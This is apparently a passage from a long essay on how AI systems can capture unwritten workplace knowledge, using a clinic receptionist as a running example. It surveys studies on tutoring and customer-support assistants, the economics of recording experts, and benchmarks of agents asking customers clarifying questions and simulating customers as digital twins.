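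A second comparison makes the caring advice look even less like unwritten knowledge. In a companion study, GPT-4o itself wrote the replies, and the researchers tried giving it general tips from two university websites on correcting students. Overall, the tips worked about as well as the guidance from the conversations. They matched or exceeded it on caring, but the guidance from the conversations produced more useful replies, by 0.4 and 0.6 points. So the conversations contained something about teaching math that the general tips lacked, but the advice to be kind was already publicly available.

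A model also scored the replies. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of them, and their rankings agreed fairly well with the model's (a correlation of 0.71 overall and 0.54 for usefulness). The study did not measure whether children learned more.

The companion study also varied the number of conversations. With one to three, the guidance was unreliable and the replies scored near or below the experts' own. With many more, the quality of the replies leveled off above the experts'. The main results held with newer models from Anthropic, but a weak older one, Claude 3 Haiku, could not produce helpful guidance.

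A receptionist who takes 30 calls a day would handle 320 in 11 working days. If a similar number were enough for a model to learn how she assigns the long appointments, she would soon have taken enough calls. But the clinic's diary records only her decision, not the call that led to it, whereas the tutoring records contained both the child's mistake and the expert's reply.

### Learning from the best customer-support agents

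Companies that answer customers by typed chat already have a written record of both sides of every conversation. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who handled chats for a large American business software company. An AI firm had adapted GPT-3, an early language model, to suggest replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. The firm trained the model on past chats labeled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers, so nobody had to write down what made those agents good.

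The data covered 3 million chats, and 1,636 of the agents got the assistant, most of them in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. With it, the average agent solved 15% more problems an hour, or 0.3 more on a base of about 2. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30%. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months and no assistant. When the software went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they got it, so they had apparently learned something from its suggestions. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little.

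Managers decided who got the assistant first, so the comparison was not randomized. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore followed the same agents before and after they got access. They also analyzed a small randomized pilot, which gave similar results.

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, later ran a large randomized experiment with an assistant trained partly on past service chats. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assistant helped agents finish sooner and raised customers' ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to come back within three days with the same issue. The weakest agents again gained the most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back, perhaps because the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once. As in the tutoring study, quality improved most clearly in how the help came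 across to the person receiving it.

Thousands of customers ask these two companies about the same product or refund policy, so a chat with one customer helps with the next. A developer working for the clinic lacks this advantage. In the earlier model of clinics, the companies' records are about the shared part of what customers need. At the software company, the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom seen but which appeared often enough in the training data. When there was too little data on a topic, it made no suggestion.

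The best support agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, so that they don't spend time on the wrong problem. A model trained on their chats should pick up this habit, which would be useful with a customer whose situation isn't recorded anywhere.

### What physicists learn by talking

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the newest expert knowledge is the least likely to be written down. Harry Collins, the sociologist who divided tacit knowledge into kinds, spent 45 years among physicists who look for gravitational waves. He once sent some of them a paper by a physics professor who doubted that the standard detectors could detect the waves. One physicist thought the paper looked professional, with clear figures and well-explained equations. They still recognized it as fringe science and chose not to study it further, because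 they had never heard of the journal or the author, the same few people kept citing each other, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity from a dispute long over.

Collins and Thorne say that physicists acquire this kind of judgment during their apprenticeship and by talking in small, closed groups, where language models are not present. Yet several of the physicists' reasons can be checked in written sources. A model could look up the author's publications and count how often the journal's authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might learn similar criteria from text, but say physicists would not want statistics to replace their judgment, because a new idea has no written support at first and would always be rejected. They did not give the fringe paper to any model, so their case doesn't show how one would have judged it.

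Collins and Thorne tested models on a modified puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning a car by switching to the third. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried advised the contestant to switch, and none considered that the prizes might have changed in value. All ten people whose answers were counted did consider it, but Collins and Thorne had discarded four other people's answers, including a bare "yes", the same answer the models gave.

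Collins and Thorne expected models to solve this version within a year or two, once people had discussed it in writing. They conclude that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down more solutions, and that models fail on questions nobody has discussed. The AI-found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is hard to reconcile with that conclusion, because no text contained the answer.

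Their example of an early laser better supports a narrower claim, that written records can omit knowledge that is visible in the work itself. Scientists who tried to build the laser from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who knew a group with a working laser copied its layout and mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept the connecting wire short, which turned out to be essential, though a builder could succeed without knowing why. The explanation reached the written literature only later. A model trained on every circuit diagram of the time would have missed the need for a short wire, as the scientists working from diagrams did. But anyone who looked at the working laser could see where the capacitor was, and a camera could have recorded it.

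The obstacle was therefore access, and Collins and Thorne largely agree. They can imagine a language model joining a group of physicists and picking up understanding from their conversation, as Collins did, although the model, like Collins, would lack the members' broad training in physics. They also think letting models learn from speech in general would be dangerous, since scientific groups work by controlling whose talk counts. The clinic has a smaller version of this problem. A model trained on conversations at the front desk would pick up how the staff use "urgent", but it would also pick up a new receptionist's mistakes, and someone would have to tell it whose usage to follow.

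### Who makes the records

An organization can create missing records by asking its staff or by recording them as they work.

Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, built an agent that questions employees to document a table of company data, starting with only the table's name and column headings. After questioning an employee, the agent rewrote its description of the table, scored the result, listed the gaps, and decided whether to continue with that person or try another. It began with junior staff and gave priority to anyone they recommended. In 864 simulated companies and settings, the agent recovered the complete facts 94.9% of the time, sometimes without speaking to the one specialist who had known all of them at the start.

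The employees in these simulations were also language models. The researchers gave them facts about columns, which real employees can usually state and seldom have a reason to hide. The result shows that an agent can follow referrals and piece together scattered facts, which would help in a hospital with 40 receptionists. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could get the physiotherapist to talk about his back, or learn a skill from someone who cannot describe it.

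People don't have to be able to explain their work for it to be recorded. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI systems already learn from transcripts, data that vehicles send back, and records of where experts look.

Each kind of recording would capture something different at the clinic. Phone calls would include the slow speech and apologies that may lead the receptionist to allow an hour. A recording of her screen would show her passing over a free slot, but not why. Staff messages might include the physiotherapist's text about his back, and a recorded staff meeting might include an argument about who counts as urgent. Nobody mentions the Hales in a typical week, so from a month of all four, a model could learn that Mr. and Mrs. Hale never come in together, but not why.

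Recording more raises the limit on what a model can learn, mostly about things that happen often and either in front of a microphone or on a screen. The recordings include patients' voices and health problems, so the clinic could not give them to a software company without the patients' agreement.

### The Codifier's Curse

The people whose skills are most worth recording may lose by it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this the Codifier's Curse. In their model, the knowledge that machines can use grows partly through ordinary research and partly at the rate

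*βT*,

where *T* is the time that experts spend on work nobody can yet measure, such as checking what an AI system has done, and *β* is how efficiently digital systems capture what they do. An expert earns a premium for handling unusual cases. Each time the expert handles one and the system logs the answer, that case becomes an ordinary example, and the supply of cases that justify the premium shrinks. A receptionist who corrected a booking agent whenever it gave half an hour to someone who needed a full one would be training it to manage without her.

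Catalini and colleagues compare workers' decision to sell records of their work to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by agreeing, although everyone would be better off if they all refused. Suppose a software company offers 100 receptionists $3,000 each for a year of recorded calls with notes. Each set of recordings improves the company's booking agent enough to reduce every receptionist's future earnings by $100. Whatever the other 99 do, a receptionist who accepts is $2,900 better off than if she refuses. But if all 100 accept, each gains $3,000 and loses $10,000, which leaves her $7,000 worse off than if nobody had accepted.

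The argument depends on experts being interchangeable. Catalini and colleagues say that the necessary experience is rarely unique to one person, so if one expert refuses, a competitor will take the money. That is plausible for recognizing callers who need longer, because receptionists all over the country can do it. It fails for what the receptionist knows about the Hales, which no competitor can sell to the clinic. The receptionist could hold out for a better price, although the clinic is the only buyer and wouldn't pay much. The curse therefore applies more to knowledge that would be useful elsewhere than to knowledge about one customer.

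Catalini and colleagues call the automation of experts inevitable, but this is a theoretical prediction, and they do not estimate *β*. *β* would be small at a clinic that kept only a paper diary. It could be larger at a call center that logs every word. The employer there may not need to offer anyone $3,000, because staff produce the records as they work.

Knowledge that a company has captured also goes out of date, as the clinic's use of "urgent" does, and somebody has to replace it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best support agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If those agents stop working out their own answers, the next version of the assistant will have fewer good examples of how to handle new problems. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes a related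 economic model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which people who learn about their own situation usually add to general knowledge too. If AI agents give them less reason to learn, general knowledge can also shrink, and in the worst case useful knowledge gradually disappears.

### Control moves with the knowledge

Hayek argued for leaving decisions to the person on the spot because nobody could move local knowledge to the center. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens when AI can move much of that knowledge. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each running one branch. Whoever owns a branch decides how to use it, and ownership affects how hard a manager works to learn about local customers.

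Let *V* be the extra value that a manager creates with a little more effort when she works with headquarters on her own branch. Headquarters can multiply this by *λ*, which is at least 1, if it coordinates both branches. On her own, the manager could still create a fraction *α* of it. The three parties split the proceeds according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they might have joined. If headquarters owns the branches, the manager's reward for extra effort includes *λV*/6. If she owns hers, it includes *V*/6 plus *αV*/2, because she could walk away and run the branch alone. The rest of her reward is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when

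*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

Headquarters also has a stronger incentive when it owns the branches, so central ownership creates more value overall under this condition. If a manager could create a fifth of the value on her own, coordination would have to multiply the value of her effort by more than 1.6.

That calculation assumes that local knowledge can be transferred from the managers to headquarters. If the knowledge exists only in the managers' heads, headquarters cannot use the second branch without its manager, so it gains no coordination benefit from owning both branches. In that case the managers should own them, as Hayek would have expected. Once the knowledge is recorded, headquarters can own it along with the branch and again benefit from coordinating the two branches.

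Suppose the clinic belongs to a chain. As long as only the receptionist knows which patients need an hour and which must not meet, head office has to leave the scheduling to her. With a model trained on her calls and a file of her rules, head office could fill every clinic's empty slots centrally.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing, though their best examples are older than language models. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields had a computer system that told each store when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the company had removed decision-making from the stores. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers then chose what each store would stock. Both companies relied on sales figures, which are much easier to collect than a receptionist's judgment. These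 examples show that firms centralize decisions when they can move the information needed to make them, but they don't show that firms can now move tacit knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give reasons some decisions might stay local. Models do worse on rare situations with little data, and on people with unusual preferences. Laws may require a human to decide, or customers may insist on one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but the Hales are an extreme case of a rare situation, since the relevant data is a single fact about two people. Knowledge can also move from the center to the branches. If a chain gave each receptionist a model containing everything it had learned at its other clinics, she could have more decisions to make, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect centralization to win where the branches depend heavily on each other.

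Staff who expect to lose control can act before it happens. The physiotherapist would stop texting about his back if he learned that the company trained a model on staff messages, and the receptionist might not tell anyone about the next pair like the Hales if her rules kept her in charge of the diary. The clinic's recordings would then contain less of what it wanted, even as their number grew.

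## Whether AI systems can find out by asking

A model could detect from a month of the clinic's recordings that Mr. and Mrs. Hale never come in together, but it would have to ask the receptionist why. Voss had never seen anyone use an agent to figure out what customers want, and partly for that reason thought people would keep doing this kind of work. Researchers have now begun to test how well agents can do it.

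### From the request to the last question

The agent must first notice that the request is incomplete. The clinic owner's two sentences about online booking look like a complete order and contain no hint of trouble in the waiting room. Once the agent notices a gap, it has to judge whether a question is worth the customer's time, because it can often guess safely or look up the answer in the diary.

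The agent then has to ask a question the customer can answer. The receptionist will probably say no if asked "Do you have any scheduling constraints?", but she will probably mention the Hales if asked "Are there patients who shouldn't meet in the waiting room?" If she replies that she keeps them apart, she might mean different days, different rooms or an hour's gap, so the agent may need to ask again.

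Finally, the agent has to decide when to stop asking questions. It misses requirements if it stops too early, but if it goes on too long, the receptionist will start giving one-word answers so that she can get back to the phone.

### When a question is worth asking

For the second step, decision theory's rule is that a question is worth asking when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose one clinic in ten has patients who must not meet. Leaving out a "keep apart" rule costs such a clinic $300 in apologies and repairs, and building the rule costs $50 at any clinic.

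If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to leave the rule out, at an expected cost of 0.1 × $300 = $30. If it asks and gets a true answer, it builds the rule only where a clinic needs it, at an expected cost of 0.1 × $50 = $5, so the answer is worth $25. The question takes three minutes of the receptionist's time, or $2.50 at $50 an hour, so the agent should ask. It shouldn't ask which shade of gray she wants for taken slots. Changing the color later costs perhaps 40 cents, so even if the agent guesses wrong half the time, the answer is worth about 20 cents.

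A question can reveal a lot about a customer without helping an AI agent choose between the options. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would not help the agent choose, but asking when they need to arrive would.

The value of an answer also depends on how reliably the agent can act on it. If the agent gets the "keep apart" rule wrong in four out of ten attempts, a clinic that needs the rule pays $50 plus an average of $120 for the failures. The expected cost after asking is then $17, compared with $30 without asking, so the answer is worth only $13. If the agent got the rule wrong nine times out of ten, the expected cost after asking would be $32, and the agent would do better not to ask even if the question were free.

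Huang and colleagues therefore define the value of a question for a particular agent as

*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*),

where *h* is the conversation so far, *V* is the agent's expected score if it simply carries on, and *Q* is its expected score if it first asks question *z*. They estimate this by replaying the same conversation several times with and without the question, keeping the user's hidden goal the same. A small predictor learns from these comparisons, and the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is positive. The researchers repeat the comparisons as training proceeds, because an agent that gets better at using answers has more to gain from them. With Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the method had the highest average score in all ten test settings and beat the best alternative on a travel-planning test by 13.2 percentage points.

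The method needs simulated users because nobody can make a real receptionist forget a question and restart the conversation. It also chooses only among questions that a fixed procedure supplies. If none of them mentions patients who shouldn't meet, the agent can't estimate how useful it would be to ask about such patients.

### How often agents ask

Agents seldom ask unless their developers have set them up to do so. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or writing a sales report, and made six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and carries out its actions. In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete runs. In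 the fourth, they asked in 26.6%. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers can probably raise it without waiting for a better model.

The agents were worst at asking about missing constraints. They completed 77.0% of the tasks with full information and 13.8% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, they completed 77.5%, but they broke a constraint in about 95% of runs and never completed a task without breaking one. The researchers deliberately gave the agents tools for breaking the constraints, so violations may be less common in ordinary work.

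Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and substituted the average result of fully informed agents on the same task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Fully informed agents succeeded 76.5% of the time, which implies that agents asked in only about 4% of the runs without constraints. An agent can tell that it is stuck when it doesn't know its goal, but it can finish the job without noticing that a constraint is missing. The rule about the Hales is a missing constraint of this kind, and the clinic's first calendar seemed to work until its second day.

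Deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations, also tend not to ask. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) started from two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent. They collected 203 pairs of queries in which someone reworded a question after receiving an answer. In 176 pairs, the final query added information that the first lacked, such as a time period, a precise technical term or a preference about the answer.

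Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from existing test queries. In one, they replaced "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". They gave the altered queries to three agents, which most often showed no sign of noticing the gap. When the agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. Their reports met the original need less well, but there was no significant drop in how well their citations supported their claims. A user could therefore get a well-documented answer to the wrong question. Stating an assumption didn't seem to help, since in three of the four conditions those runs lost more quality than the ones in which the agent noticed nothing. That may be because agents notice only the worst gaps.

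### Interviews about websites and ski resorts

*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 101 website descriptions to test what happens when developers tell a model to ask what a customer wants. Three doctoral students turned each description into a full list of requirements, then wrote a vague request that omitted many of the details. The 632 missing details, about six per website, were the implicit requirements that the model, as interviewer, had to find. They concerned how users interact with the site, what it contains or how it looks.

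The model under test received the vague request and could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time. Another model played the customer. It revealed a detail only if a question touched on it, and otherwise said it had no preference. Of the seven models tested, DeepSeek V3.2 recovered the most implicit requirements, 32%. GPT-5.2 recovered 13%, although it nearly always used all 20 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered 8% after asking about six. When the models could reason before each question, they asked useful questions earlier but tended to stop sooner, and most didn't find more requirements overall.

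The models hardly ever raised the subject of appearance, and they found at most 1% of the requirements about it. The simulated customer had its preferences written down and would have revealed them if asked, so this result can't be due to any difficulty people may have in putting their taste in websites into words.

Interviews elicited much more in an earlier experiment. Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had GPT-4o interview students who played either the owner of a hair and nail salon or the manager of a ski resort with three locations. In 33 interviews, GPT-4o fully elicited 61% of the requirements and partly elicited another 13% when given the better of two sets of instructions. Reviewers found that it made about as many common interviewing mistakes as students trained to interview had made in a previous study. About 60% of its questions built on something specific to the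 conversation with the better instructions, compared with 43% under the other set. But each scenario had only 8 or 12 requirements, mostly for popular kinds of features, and a person talking about a business may volunteer things that ReqElicitGym's customer would not.

The more successful instructions were three sentences long and told the model to "bombard" the customer with questions. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later tested them in ReqElicitGym, where they raised the share of implicit requirements recovered to 39%, from 13% with the standard instructions. Low scores in that test are therefore partly due to the instructions the models were given.

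The second paper's main contribution is OntoAgent, an interviewer that works from a checklist. A model builds the checklist by reading earlier requests for websites, five of each type, and sorting their details under headings such as search or login. During the interview, OntoAgent picks the most relevant item it hasn't covered, turns it into a question, and drops a heading if the customer has no interest in it. It recovered 69% of the implicit requirements, while the best of the other methods recovered 52%. For requirements about appearance, the figures were 55% and 17%.

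| What the interviewer had | Share of implicit requirements found |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with standard instructions | 13% |
| The checklist | 41% |
| An order based on the first request | 58% |
| An order updated after each answer | 64% |
| The ability to drop irrelevant headings | 69% |

(Each row adds to the one above.)

Earlier customers' needs can thus suggest questions for later ones, just as a developer who had learned about the Hales would ask the next clinic about similar patients. The test gave OntoAgent some advantage, because its checklist and the 101 scenarios came from different entries in the same collection of website descriptions. OntoAgent would ask a clinic about patients like the Hales only if an earlier request had mentioned something similar.

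### Freelance jobs, from questions to working software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could go on to build what the customer wanted. Several of the researchers work for Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They selected 100 real software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read each client's original request and conversation with the freelancer, and identified the requirements that mattered. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked the tasks for consistency.

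In the test, a coding agent gets an incomplete request and some files. It can question a simulated client, played by the smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna, without limit. The simulated client has the complete requirements, and a second model checks each reply before the agent sees it. When the agent stops asking, the researchers start two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software without further help. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. The test has 512 of these questions, about five per job. The runs are separate so that these questions don't give the agent hints while it builds the software.

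The understanding score gives half credit for a partly correct answer. The software score counts a job only if the program passes every test.

| Model | Understanding | Jobs delivered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% | 57% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 81.3% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76.8% | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.9% | 49% |
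| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.8% | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.2% | 39% |

With only 100 jobs, each delivery score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the order of the top few models could be due to chance.

Delivery scores are lower than understanding scores partly because a job fails if even one requirement is unmet. Astra's software met 88.5% of the individual requirements. If each job had five requirements and failures were independent, it would have delivered only about 54% of the jobs (0.885⁵). It delivered more because its failures tended to fall in the same jobs.

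In other cases, an agent understood a requirement but failed to implement it. In one job, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that badly formed historical data should produce an error, while a valid but empty history should produce an empty result. But its program converted the data into a list before checking it, which turned one kind of invalid data into a valid empty list and prevented the error.

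Each of the nine models correctly explained between 6% and 8% of all requirements but built software that failed to meet them. Such cases made up about two-thirds of the requirements that Astra, the strongest model, failed to deliver, but only a third of those that GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest, failed to deliver. Astra's failures thus came mostly from building the software, while GLM-5.3 Flash more often had an incomplete or wrong idea of what the client wanted. The figures may overstate the models' understanding, since each question named a topic that the model might not have thought of while building.

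Li and colleagues also ran two of the cheaper models without letting them ask anything, and again with the complete requirements from the start.

| Jobs delivered | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

This is strong evidence for the weak conclusion, that whoever specifies software needs contact with the customer. It also counts against the broadest reading of premise 5, that a model has no way to get a customer's facts. Between the first column and the second, the models got the missing facts by asking, without any retraining.

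Some of the drop, though, comes from agents failing to learn technical conventions that a real client might have left to the freelancer, such as how to start the program and what format its output should take. These were among the hidden requirements, and the researchers had told the agents to ask about them. An agent that guesses the wrong format can fail every test even if its program does what the client wanted.

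Agents also tended to stop asking too early. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully revealed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the first request, depending on the model. The agents worked out some of the rest from the files or from partial answers. Even when the client had fully revealed a requirement, the agents explained it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time.

The two cheaper models did worse when they were allowed to keep asking questions while they wrote code. Luna's delivery score fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%, possibly because they confused their earlier assumptions with what the client had told them since. The experiment did not fully test Brooks's advice to build early and learn from the client's reactions. Brooks expected the main benefit to come from clients getting new ideas when they saw a draft, but the simulated client's requirements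 were fixed from the beginning.

The 32% in ReqElicitGym, published in February 2026, and the 87.5% in SWE-Clar, published in October, can't be used to measure progress over those eight months because the tests used different models and scored them differently. ReqElicitGym's score is the share of missing details that the interviewer's questions uncovered, while SWE-Clar also gave agents credit for what they inferred or found in the files. The closest figure in SWE-Clar is the 34% to 54% that clients fully revealed, but it comes from a different kind of job and a more forthcoming customer.

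### When the simulated customer knows every answer

The main objection to most of these tests is that the simulated customer starts with a complete list of answers. An agent that asks the right question gets a true and definite reply, so the tests measure how well it retrieves existing requirements. They don't measure whether it could help a customer form a requirement, the way the gray boxes helped the clinic's owner.

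SWE-Clar shows how a test can leave out this part of the work. When a client had changed a requirement during the original job, Li and colleagues kept only the final version. Their simulated client therefore starts with requirements that the real client may have worked out over weeks with a freelancer. Among jobs where requirements came up after the first request, about 69% of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest later. The client may have known some of the later ones all along and thought of others during the job, but the message dates can't show which. The researchers also left out design work that was hard to grade objectively, where customers may be especially likely to know what they want only when they see it.

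The tests cover one of the four kinds of unwritten knowledge at the clinic. The receptionist can explain about the Hales as soon as somebody brings them up, and ReqElicitGym's customer works the same way. A model that recovers 13% of such details has a real weakness, and one that recovers 69% would be useful at the clinic. The tests leave out the other three kinds. A simulated customer has no skill it can't describe, like the receptionist's with long appointments, no colleagues who use "urgent" in their own way, and no bad back to hide from its employer. Good scores therefore don't show that an agent could learn any of these three kinds by asking.

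A simulated customer can also be harder to interview than a person. Jin and colleagues compared theirs with the people in 33 interviews about a salon and a ski resort. When a person had revealed a requirement, the simulated customer withheld it 13% of the time, and when a person had revealed nothing, it revealed something 8% of the time. These people, whom Jin and colleagues call real users, were probably students playing a part, because the scenarios and the number of interviews in each exactly match those of Korn and colleagues.

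One of those students was more like a customer with no answer ready. When the model asked how a booking would work, starting from the first page, the student replied, "I'm not really sure, could you help me with that?" The model described a home page and then a screen for choosing a service. A human consultant might have done the same, and it could be a good way to get a reaction. But the requirement then comes from the interviewer rather than the customer, and Korn and colleagues noticed that the model's suggestions sometimes steered the conversation. If wants are partly constructed, a customer who agrees to the first suggestion might have agreed just as readily to a different one.

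### Studies with real stakeholders

Some studies have used people with a real interest in the software. For *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) worked with eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' computer systems for attacks. Staff had held 12 roughly hour-long interviews with analysts, managers and directors about how they work. The researchers' system, LENS, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the transcripts and a description of the company's software tools. It extracted what people had asked for, then inferred what else might help them.

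In one interview, someone described assessing analysts' performance and asked for the relevant information in one place. Although nobody had requested it in the interview, LENS also proposed software to transcribe and screen the analysts' recorded calls, because team leads were spending two hours a month per analyst listening to them.

LENS inferred 104 such requirements. Two of the company's experts, who were not among the authors, judged on average that 75% of them would save time. One expected a large saving from 57% of the suggestions and the other from only 27%. Their most common complaint was a lack of technical detail, and some suggestions relied on tools to do things they couldn't do. The figures imply that people openly made only about 16 requests in all 12 interviews, so most of the ideas came from inference. But the experts were judging whether an idea looked useful, and nobody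 built the software. Sivakumar and colleagues present the inferred requirements as starting points for further discussion.

LENS did no interviewing. It relied on people who had already persuaded their colleagues to talk for an hour about what slows them down. It sometimes misread a remark that a task was manual as a request to automate it, or "That's automated now, right?" as a request for something the company already had. An agent taking part in the conversation could have asked what the speaker meant.

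In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026), 26 software engineering students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new program for writing code. Their experience with such programs varied. GPT-4o then rewrote the requirements using what each participant had reported about their education and experience, and the participants compared the new versions with their originals.

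Participants generally preferred the rewritten versions, including for how well they matched what the participants had meant. In 43% of cases, they said the rewrite added something they considered important but had not stated. In 35%, they said it helped them understand their own requirement, and they found a factual or logical error in only 5%. Nine participants complained that a rewrite had lost some of the meaning or drifted from the point. Participants also knew that an AI model had written the rewrites, and they may have preferred them partly for their more polished wording.

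Mircea and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Hymel and Johnson, in which 50 people submitted ideas for projects. A human expert and GPT-4 each turned every idea into requirements. The people who submitted the ideas rated GPT-4's requirements as closer to what they wanted than the expert's, and about as complete.

In both studies the model guessed and the customer corrected it, which is how Naur's Group A helped Group B. Mircea and colleagues interpret the 43% as tacit details that the rewriting revealed. But the yes-or-no answers don't show whether participants had already wanted those things or began to want them when they read about them. The researchers could have tested this by giving similar groups of participants different suggestions and checking whether each group wanted what was suggested to it.

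## Simulated customers and trials with real ones

Every question an agent asks and every draft it shows takes some of the customer's time. A company that sells booking software to clinics might therefore try to learn what clinics want without interviewing them. It could have a language model predict what the owners would say, or release a version of the product and watch what they do with it.

### Building a simulated customer

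The simulated clients used to test coding agents are given a list of the right answers. When a company uses a simulated customer to make predictions, nobody has the answers yet, so the model has to infer them from the information it has about the person.

The simplest method is a persona prompt, a few lines telling the model to answer as a particular kind of customer, such as a 52-year-old woman who owns a clinic in a small town. A more detailed version adds a person's answers to a long survey, or the transcript of a long interview, to the model's context. The model then answers new questions in character. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that many companies already hold suitable material, such as loyalty-program records and repeated surveys of the same customers.

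Researchers call a simulation of one real person a digital twin. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) distinguishes twins from synthetic respondents, which represent a group, such as physicians, and don't have to match any particular person. A company choosing a feature for 5,000 clinics could use either, but a developer who wants to know what one clinic's owner thinks needs a twin.

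### Scoring the predictions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for *Twin-2K-500*, spending almost two and a half hours on each person. The 500 questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and other topics. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, then predicted each person's answers to 88 questions the researchers had held back. These questions came from well-known psychology experiments and a study of which products people would buy at various prices.

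A yes-or-no prediction scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A numerical prediction scores 1 minus the error divided by the range of the scale, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7%. When people answered the same questions again two to four weeks later, their new answers scored only 81.7% against their earlier ones.

Toubia and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and get 88%. That sounds nearly perfect until one learns that random guessing scored 59.2%, which comes to 72% by the same division. It is more informative to ask how far the twins got from guessing toward people's own consistency:

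(71.7 − 59.2) / (81.7 − 59.2) = 0.56.

The best-known digital twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The original 2024 simulations predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants repeated their own answers. A November 2026 revision of the study used Claude Opus 5.5 and compared several kinds of background material. The model never saw a person's answer to the question it was predicting.

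| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given a person's age, sex, race and politics, the model predicted their answers only slightly better than always guessing the sample's most common answer. Given both the interview and the survey, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

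### Predicting the average customer

A company that sells one product to everybody can often make do with averages. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) uses 57 surveys in which a total of 9,300 people each saw one idea for a personal-care product and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy it. Two of the nine researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive.

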